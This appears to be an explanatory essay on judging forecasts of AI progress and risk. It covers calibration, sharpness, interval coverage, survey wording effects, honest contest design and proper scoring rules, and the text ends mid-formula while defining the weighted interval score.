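# Balancing sharpness and calibration in forecasts of AI progress and risk

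## What calibration and sharpness are, and why wide intervals are not enough

Forecasts of AI progress and risk predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and what harm they may cause, usually with a probability for each prediction. They come from forecasting tournaments, surveys of researchers, statistical models and individual experts. Meteorologists and statisticians have already worked out most of the theory for judging forecasts, helped by being able to check weather forecasts every day.

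That theory rests on two properties, and a forecaster can have either without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen. *Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome.

Sharpness and calibration are judged differently for different forms of forecast. The simplest form is the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance that an AI system passes a certain professional exam by the end of next year. A probability is sharper the closer it is to 0 or 1. Another common form is an interval, as when a forecaster is 90% sure that the top score on some benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI systems, often marked from 0 to 100%) will be between 55% and 80% in December. Narrower intervals are sharper, and forecasters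 can check their calibration by measuring *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have coverage of about 90%. The fullest form is a probability distribution over a score or a date, from which a reader can take any interval. The 90% interval, for example, runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability is called a timeline forecast.

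An interval is usually judged narrow or wide by comparison with the *base rate*, meaning how often events of this kind have happened before, or how widely quantities of this kind have varied. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast built from the historical record. A 90% interval 25 points wide is therefore sharp for a benchmark on which scores have varied by 60 points a year, but not for one on which they have barely moved.

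### Calibration is cheap

Suppose an evaluator asks a forecaster for 90% intervals on 100 questions, each about the top score on some benchmark at the end of the year. The forecaster answers "0 to 100%" on ninety questions and "101 to 102%", which no score can reach, on the other ten. Ninety of the 100 intervals contain the true score, so coverage is exactly 90%, even though the answers give no information about AI.

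Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, report that when they asked students in class for 95% intervals, some pointed out that answering "zero to one billion" to 95% of the questions would suit the task well, though it would often be a poor habit in real life.

An evaluator can block the trick by checking coverage separately for each kind of answer. The "0 to 100%" intervals contained the truth every time and the impossible ones never did, so neither kind had 90% coverage. But a forecaster can pass this check without distinguishing one question from another. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will a new model take first place on this benchmark this quarter?", and the answer is yes for 30 of them. A forecaster who knows only the base rate says 30% every time and is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who follows the laboratories closely,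 says 90% on 20 questions, of which 18 come out yes, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 do. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but only the second set of forecasts shows which benchmarks are more likely to get a new leader. The ability to separate events that happen from events that do not is called *discrimination*.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both have a calibration error of zero.

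Calibration does not even require knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998, as Foster and Hart recount, that a procedure can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the outcomes, using only its own past forecasts and their results and choosing each new forecast partly at random. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from an uninformative procedure. For AI forecasts, this result matters mostly in principle, since nobody has the long run of settled questions that such a procedure needs. The calibrated but uninformative forecasts that evaluators will see in practice are ones that repeat the base rate.

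A simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows how little we can learn from coverage. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a "state of the atmosphere" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. Four forecasters predict the outcome. The ideal forecaster sees the state and issues exactly the right distribution. The base-rate forecaster ignores the state and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster sees the state but blends in a second distribution centred one unit too high or too low. The last forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, two of whom centre the distribution in the wrong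 place while the third makes it too wide.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals | Width of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.35 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.49 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.52 |
| Base-rate | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.91 |

A central 90% interval of a normal distribution spans 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so the ideal forecaster's interval is 2 × 1.645 × 1 = 3.29 wide and the base-rate forecaster's is 2 × 1.645 × √2 = 4.65. The base-rate forecaster's intervals are 41% wider, but coverage differs by about one percentage point across the four forecasters, which is too little to identify the expert.

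### Narrow intervals that miss

Narrow intervals are not good in themselves. A forecaster who gives 90% intervals five points wide on 100 benchmark questions may look well informed until the results arrive. If only 40 of the intervals contain the true value, people who relied on them will have planned for about ten misses and gotten sixty.

People asked for intervals nearly always make them too narrow. In a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, cited by Yaniv and Foster, students gave 98% intervals for a series of unknown quantities, and the intervals missed 42% of the time instead of 2%. Experts make the same mistake. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, compared IT professionals and university students on questions about the IT industry and the students' campus, so that each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. People's 90% intervals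 typically contain the truth about half the time, and in this study experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were probably also narrower, which would explain why they didn't contain it more often.

Language models have shown the same fault. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on order-of-magnitude puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Intervals with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer 65% of the time on average. Raising the stated confidence hardly changed this rate. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. The puzzles test estimation rather than forecasting, and the models are now well behind the frontier, so these results don't show how well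 a current model would forecast AI progress.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the model's intervals using questions with known answers. They measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval, then moved both ends of every new interval outward by the distance that would have caught 99% of the known answers. Coverage rose to 99%, as the method guarantees when the new questions resemble the old ones. The *interval score*, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing and where lower is better, fell by 54%. The wider intervals were therefore better even after accounting for their width. This correction requires a stock of settled questions of the same kind, which most forecasters of AI lack.

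### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues say that a good forecaster maximises sharpness *subject to* calibration, so the best of the calibrated forecasters is the one with the narrowest intervals. This rule excludes the narrow intervals that miss, because they aren't calibrated. The base-rate forecaster is calibrated but ranks below any calibrated forecaster with narrower intervals.

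The order also reflects a difference between the two properties. Sharpness is a property of the forecast alone, so anyone can measure the width of a timeline forecast on the day it comes out. Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and measuring it takes many of both. A single outcome inside a 90% interval does little to distinguish a good forecaster from a very vague one, because it is likely for both. Readers can see at once that one forecaster's range for some AI capability is 5 years and another's is 40, but they may wait decades to learn which range was justified.

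*Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) later restated the principle, adding that the forecaster maximises sharpness on the basis of the available information. How narrow an interval can justifiably be therefore depends on what anyone could know. A forecast of next month's benchmark scores can be narrow, while a forecast of the year in which AI systems can do most human jobs may have to be very wide, in which case its width is not a fault.

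The principle also needs a strong enough definition of calibration. Gneiting and colleagues proposed the principle as a deliberately loose conjecture and showed that some weaker definitions are not enough. They constructed forecasters who pass an overall calibration check even though their forecasts are narrower, on average, than those of someone who knows the true odds. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) recounts how Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 using autocalibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow that distribution. Checking coverage separately for each kind of answer is a related but less formal check. Tsyplakov doubted how useful the result was in practice, since hardly anyone achieves perfect autocalibration.

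Still, the rough version is useful on real data. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind-energy site on the border of Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts from each. A naive method took the latest observed speed and added a spread based on recent errors. A standard time-series model did somewhat better. The most elaborate method also used readings from weather towers elsewhere in the region. Their 90% intervals covered 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of outcomes, and an evaluator who saw only these figures would choose the standard model. But the average widths were 7.51, 6.55 and 5.31 metres per second. The elaborate method's intervals covered two percentage points less than the standard model's but were about a fifth narrower. The elaborate method also did best on a *proper scoring rule*, a score that rewards forecasters for reporting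 what they believe and takes account of both calibration and sharpness.

### Whether the two really compete

If giving up two points of coverage can narrow an interval by a fifth, forecasters may be right to make that trade, and listeners seem to want them to. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. A model that adds up accuracy and informativeness fitted the rankings. In one study, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", along with the correct answer, 159. Ninety per cent judged the first estimate better, although only the second contained the correct answer. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an earlier experiment in which participants imagined being a senator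 choosing between two aides based on such estimates. The same kind of model predicted their choices.

The participants' preference for the narrow interval in the UN example is more reasonable than it sounds. That interval missed 159 by only 9, and its midpoint (145) is slightly closer to 159 than the wide interval's (175). Whether the narrow interval was the better choice depends on the confidence level, which neither interval stated. If both were 90% intervals, the narrow one would have an interval score of 190 and the wide one 250, and since lower is better, the participants chose well. If both were 95% intervals, the penalty for missing would double, raising the narrow one's score to 370 while the wide one's stayed at 250, so the wide interval would have been the better choice.

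In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster turned from listeners to the people who produce estimates. They gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people each. One group picked intervals from ready-made scales of varying coarseness, answering as they would a friend in casual conversation, and their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time. Another group was asked for 95% intervals, which contained it 43% of the time. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, and these intervals contained it 45% of the time. The 95% intervals were not significantly wider than the other groups' intervals. The median person giving them would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. That would turn an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States into a range from below zero to 740 million.

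Yaniv and Foster conclude that people use an interval's width to signal roughly how big their error might be, rather than choosing an interval meant to contain the truth. They do this fairly well. The correlation between width and error, on a logarithmic scale, averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups. Someone who guesses a date to the nearest decade, for example, is usually wrong by no more than a couple of decades. Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners appreciate a precise estimate immediately but discover that it was wrong only later, if at all. That delay is very long for a forecast about AI in the 2040s, so the temptation to be precise should be strong.

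The width of an interval is still an unreliable sign of how much a forecaster knows. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who give narrower intervals contain the true value less often, while intervals contain it more often on questions where people tend to give narrower ones. If a forecaster gives a narrower interval on one AI question than on another, that is some evidence that they know more about the first. If they give a narrower interval than another forecaster on the same question, they may just be bolder.

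*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a LessWrong essay that Mandelkern co-wrote, argues that these results need not mean people's beliefs are overconfident. It holds that people answering under uncertainty are guessing, and that a good guess balances being right against being informative. Someone asked who will win a party's nomination can name the favourite or the top two, and naming two is safer but less informative. A commenter on the essay adds that it is not clear that participants in most of these experiments had any reason to give calibrated intervals.

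This may well be right about the psychology, but it doesn't justify publishing "90%" next to an interval the forecaster doesn't hold with 90% confidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that some capability arrives before 2029 and a 5% chance that it arrives after 2050. Those beliefs fix the 90% interval at 2029 to 2050. Writing "2031 to 2038, 90% confidence" to sound useful misreports the belief, and so does writing "2027 to 2100" to be safe. A listener can fairly complain that 21 years is too wide to plan with, but the width reflects how little anyone knows. The forecaster can honestly give a narrower interval by stating a lower confidence level. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster's 50% intervals are less than half as wide as the 90% ones, and both are calibrated.

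A forecaster can also become calibrated without giving up knowledge, as Foster and Hart show for probabilities of events. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, replacing every "70%" with "40%" corrects the forecasts. The days stay sorted as before, so the forecaster's expertise in sorting them is preserved. This correction requires hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that one can do about as well in the long run by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number.

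Forecasters still face a real trade-off one step earlier, when they decide what information to use. Pohle works it out in the same simulated world, with a forecaster who sees the state of the atmosphere with an error of variance *v*. Taking the noisy reading at face value gives an average squared error of 1 + *v*, while ignoring it and stating the base rate gives 2. So once *v* exceeds 1, taking the reading at face value is worse than ignoring it. The forecaster can do better than either by shrinking the reading towards the long-run average, dividing it by 1 + *v*, and widening the distribution to match. The error is then 1 + *v*/(1 + *v*), which is always below 2. With *v* = 3, the three errors are 4, 2 and 1.75.

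Someone building a timeline model faces this choice with every trend they consider adding. A growth rate fitted to a few years of benchmark scores is a noisy measure of a real trend. Taking it at face value makes the forecast narrow and probably wrong, while leaving it out makes the forecast wide and uninformative. It is best to give it partial weight, but the right weight depends on *v*, which the forecaster can estimate only from past forecasts whose outcomes are known.

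## Asking for AI forecasts in a form that can be scored

Forecasters can learn from past forecasts how much weight to give a noisy trend only if someone can score those forecasts, and many public statements about AI are too vague to score. Before the outcome is known, an evaluator needs a number from the forecaster, a date, and a settlement rule that specifies what evidence will decide the question and who will judge it. If the forecast is about a quantity or a date rather than a yes-or-no event, the evaluator also needs to know its spread. Evaluators usually get this by asking for several *quantiles*, values that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The median is the 50% quantile.

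Turning a vague idea into a question that can be scored takes some work. Many people expect AI to speed up AI research, for example. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments) for a conditional probability. If AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, how likely is it that AI progress then becomes more than three times as fast? To illustrate that speed, METR described a world that gets the previous three years' improvements, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. The answer is a number and the condition has a date, but an evaluator can score the forecast only if the condition comes true and there is an agreed list of tasks and an agreed measure of the speed of progress.

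The settlement rule for a benchmark forecast has to name the set of problems, because benchmarks change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its median expert predicted that the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But that score was for the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and models may score lower on later sets.

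### What a median leaves out

The LiveCodeBench forecast looks like a bad miss, but a median can't show how surprised each expert should have been. Suppose two panellists both gave a median of 14%, but one gave an 80% interval of 10% to 20% and the other 5% to 45%. If the question settles at 33%, both medians are off by 19 points. The interval score, where lower is better, starts with the interval's width and, for an 80% interval, adds ten points for each point by which the outcome falls outside. The narrow forecast therefore scores 10 + 10 × 13 = 140 and the wide one 40. If the benchmark had settled at 16%, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with 10 against 40. An evaluator who had collected only medians would have rated the two forecasts equally in both cases.

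*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the variation in LEAP's forecasts. A chart of the experts' medians would show only the disagreement, leaving out about half of the variation.

Some published aggregates are single numbers with no range around them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares the results of a 2025 survey with the median of the forecasters' medians. Readers can measure how far such a figure was from the outcome, but they can't check its calibration or sharpness.

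Three quantiles are enough to show how wide a forecast distribution is. AI Impacts, for instance, asks each AI researcher it surveys for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fits a gamma distribution to them. The tails depend heavily on the choice of curve, and a gamma distribution assumes that every milestone is eventually reached, so a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI never reaches some capability has no way to express this. For timeline forecasts, it is better to ask separately for the probability that the milestone is reached after the last year on the form or never.

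### Words, yes-or-no predictions and tallies

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The forecast has a deadline, and Christiano defined the event. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge as humans are today, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. But "high" doesn't specify a probability. When the subject is humanity losing control, some listeners would call 5% high, while others would take the word to mean more than half.

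Organisations that rely on expert judgment often try to fix this by assigning a numerical range to each phrase. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested such a scheme on 1,202 people. Participants' understanding matched the scheme better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

A week after the lecture, Christiano gave numbers in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. This is much more precise than "high", but still loose, because any risk above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reduced this to a single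 figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) then gave a three-year figure that applies only if AI companies don't take proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year comes to 27% over three years, so readers could not have worked out the three-year figure from the one-year figure. To score the lecture, an evaluator would have had to ask Christiano for a three-year probability and ask whether it depended on what the companies did.

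Yes-or-no predictions have the opposite gap, since they specify the event but not the forecaster's confidence. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and a year later the authors publish a grade and the reason for it. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

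Neither percentage measures calibration, because the same 33 hits could reflect good calibration, overconfidence or too much caution. If the authors were 48% sure of each prediction, they should have expected 33 hits and were well calibrated overall. If they were 90% sure, they should have expected 62 and were badly overconfident. If they were 20% sure, they should have expected 14 and were far too cautious.

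A tally also rewards people for picking safe predictions. Someone who made 69 predictions that each had a 95% chance of coming true, such as that an unlikely merger would not happen, would expect about 66 hits but tell readers very little. The State of AI Report notes that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", so it mostly chooses events with low base rates. A 48% hit rate may be very good for such events, but showing this would require a probability for each prediction and a baseline forecast for comparison.

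Some predictions were graded as partials because they were right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. Counting all partials as misses gives the 48%, while counting them all as hits gives 67%. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the range is 20% to 70%. The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. The AI Futures Project took more care over grading in its 2025 survey, where the organiser who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

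Asking for probabilities for several dates would remove much of the need for partial credit. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that training a single model would cost someone more than $1 billion within a year. The report later graded this a miss, but spending passed that level soon afterwards. A forecaster who had given a 25% chance of this happening within one year and 70% within three would have lost little at the first deadline and gained at the second.

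Tallies of other people's predictions have a worse problem, because whoever scores the predictions often has to invent the rule for settling them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one hit among five settled predictions as of September 2026. One of the misses is a 2016 remark by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marked it wrong because the number of radiologists grew. That is a fair way to judge the career advice, but it doesn't settle whether software was reading scans better than radiologists by 2021. A rule based on diagnostic accuracy would have tested that claim.

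### How the wording changes the answer

Even when a question asks for numbers, its wording can move the answer by decades. The AI Impacts surveys ask about each milestone in two ways. Some respondents get fixed probabilities and name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability of arrival by each. Both versions ask for points on the same curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes them as logically equivalent but reports that respondents to the 2016 survey did not treat them that way.

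The 2023 survey, of 2,778 researchers, found the same thing on a larger scale. Its main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away for people who were given years and asked for probabilities. The survey assigned the two versions of the question at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally, which gives the widely reported date of 2047. Some of the spread in the combined distribution comes from the gap between the two versions, so the distribution overstates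 how uncertain the researchers were.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, called for research into why the gap exists and which version gives better-calibrated answers. The 2023 survey could help, since it also used both versions for 39 narrower tasks, many of them expected within a few years. Scoring those forecasts would take judgment, however, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* do it within a year of choosing to, even if none tries.

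The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even larger. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, and the same chance of machines being able to do all occupations within 122 years. In 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116. This is strange because occupations seem to be made of tasks, but the two questions were not identical. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and respondents considered four particular jobs before answering the occupations question. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but it means that either date, if quoted as what AI researchers expect, partly reflects the choice of question.

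The units people answer in can change their estimates of small probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events to guide them. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible.

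The first LEAP report contained a different kind of error, because it presented a forecast of how a vote would split as the probability of an event. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The report gave the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as their average probability that it would occur.

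Two panellists with very different beliefs can give the same answer when asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid". Suppose one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 15% = 22%. Another gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects shares of 60% and 6%, which also works out at about 22%. The survey scored these answers by squared error, so the best answer for both panellists is 22%, and a reader can't tell from it whether a panellist gave rapid progress a 10% or a 30% chance.

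After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as an expected share of panellists. Asking about a vote made sense, because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote would settle the question for scoring. But correcting the report doesn't fix the answers, since some panellists probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster said he had. If the institute had also asked for each panellist's own probability, it could have reported those probabilities as the panel's beliefs and still scored the forecasts of the vote.

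### Prizes for coming first

Forecasters can have a reason to answer even a well-worded question dishonestly if only the top-ranked one gains anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two contestants forecast one event and the better score wins a prize. One believes the event has an 80% chance, the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first contestant wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

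The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, so lower is better. By her own beliefs, exaggerating worsens her expected score from 0.160 to 0.183.

| Her report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning if the best score takes the prize | Chance of winning Witkowski and colleagues' lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.160 | 20% | 50.5% |
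| 95% | 0.183 | 80% | 49.4% |

Some contestants do submit the forecast most likely to win rather than the one they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Contests that ask for a single number also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose three contestants all think a benchmark score is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100. If they all say 50, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, but if one says 49 instead, that contestant wins nearly half the time.

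Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery weighted by accuracy. With *n* contestants and one question, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

The adjustments cancel out across contestants, so their chances of winning add up to 1. A contestant can't change the others' scores, so she can improve her chance only by lowering her own expected Brier score, which means reporting what she believes. The last column of the table shows the effect. The method needs a score with an upper limit, which rules out the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened).

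Using a lottery to keep forecasters honest means that luck mostly decides who wins. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate contestant's chance of winning the prize slowly approaches 1. If one of two contestants has an expected Brier score 0.02 lower than the other's, she wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs roughly 6,800 questions for a 95% chance of the prize.

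No AI tournament has that many independent questions. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. The multi-question version also guarantees honesty only if news about one question would not change a contestant's forecasts on the others. An organiser with a few dozen AI questions would do better to pay every contestant according to their score. This attracts less publicity than a single large prize and means more payments to process, but no contestant can gain by exaggerating.

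## Choosing a scoring rule that rewards informative forecasts

Paying contestants according to their scores removes the reason to exaggerate only if the score rewards honesty, and some natural-looking scores don't. Suppose the penalty is the distance between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, so that someone who says 70% loses 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Anyone who thinks an event more likely than not therefore does best by claiming to be certain of it. The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring the distance.

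### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule takes a forecast *F* and an outcome *y* and returns a loss *S*(*F*, *y*). It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Formally, if a forecaster believes that the outcome *Y* follows the distribution *G*, then

E *S*(*G*, *Y*) ≤ E *S*(*F*, *Y*) for every alternative forecast *F*,

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from *G*. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *F* is the same as *G*, so that every misreport costs something. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard treatment. They write scores as rewards, with higher better, whereas most newer work uses losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Anyone comparing published scores should check the sign first.

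Both of the usual scores for yes-or-no events are strictly proper, and the proofs are short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. The expected log score is

−*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*).

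The slope of the loss with respect to *r* is (*r* − *p*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when *r* is above it. The loss is therefore lowest only at *r* = *p*.

The proofs also show an honest forecaster's expected loss. Setting *r* = *p* gives *p*(1 − *p*) for the Brier score and −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) for the log score. Both are largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrink towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so among calibrated forecasters the sharper ones score better.

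| Calibrated forecaster's probabilities | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.010 | 0.056 |

The Brier and log scores both penalize unjustified confidence. Someone who forecasts 90% or 10% for events that are really coin flips expects a Brier score of 0.41 and a log score of 1.20, much worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 they would get by forecasting 50%.

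A proper score can therefore distinguish between forecasters when a calibration check can't. In the earlier example, two perfectly calibrated forecasters predicted whether a new model would take first place on each of 100 benchmarks. The one who repeated the 30% base rate has an average Brier score of 0.21 and an average log score of 0.61. The one who followed the laboratories closely has average scores of 0.12 and 0.40.

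A calibration check can sometimes even rank the less useful forecaster higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, each asking whether a different one of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the "10%" cardinals won and none of the "0.5%" ones did. But its forecasts are clearly more useful, and both proper scores, summed over all 100 questions, improve: the Brier score falls from 0.99 to 0.85 and the log score from 5.6 to 3.2.

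Paleka and colleagues also warn against judging language models mainly by accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than 50% on the right answer. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 80% can't expect to score better by lying, but would score the same by saying 51% or 99%, so accuracy doesn't reward careful probabilities.

### Scores for numerical forecasts

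For a forecast of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the log score is −ln *f*(*y*), where *f* is the forecaster's probability density and *y* is what happened. This requires a complete density. The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, requires the cumulative distribution *F*(*x*), the probability that the outcome is *x* or lower:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*.

The term 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 if the outcome was *x* or lower and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *x*, the expression being integrated is just the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the outcome be *x* or lower?", and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. An equivalent formula is

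CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast typically lies from the outcome, and the second gives some of that back for admitted uncertainty. With this version, an evaluator can score a model that produces thousands of simulated futures instead of a formula. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and full distributions can compete on the same scale.

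These scores distinguish the four simulated forecasters described earlier, whose 90% intervals all contained the outcome about 90% of the time. Gneiting and colleagues report an average CRPS of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the base-rate forecaster. The log score ranks them in the same order.

Many forecasters of AI give only an interval. The interval score needs just its two ends, *l* and *u*, and the stated confidence level, 1 − α:

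IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval).

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, which gives the penalty of ten per point in the LiveCodeBench example. That figure makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by one small step. The extra width always worsens the score by one step, but the penalty for a miss falls by ten steps if the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the interval is 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves 10% on each side, as an honest central 80% interval does.

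The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines several intervals with the median *m*. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for *K* intervals as

WIS = (½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (*K* + ½),

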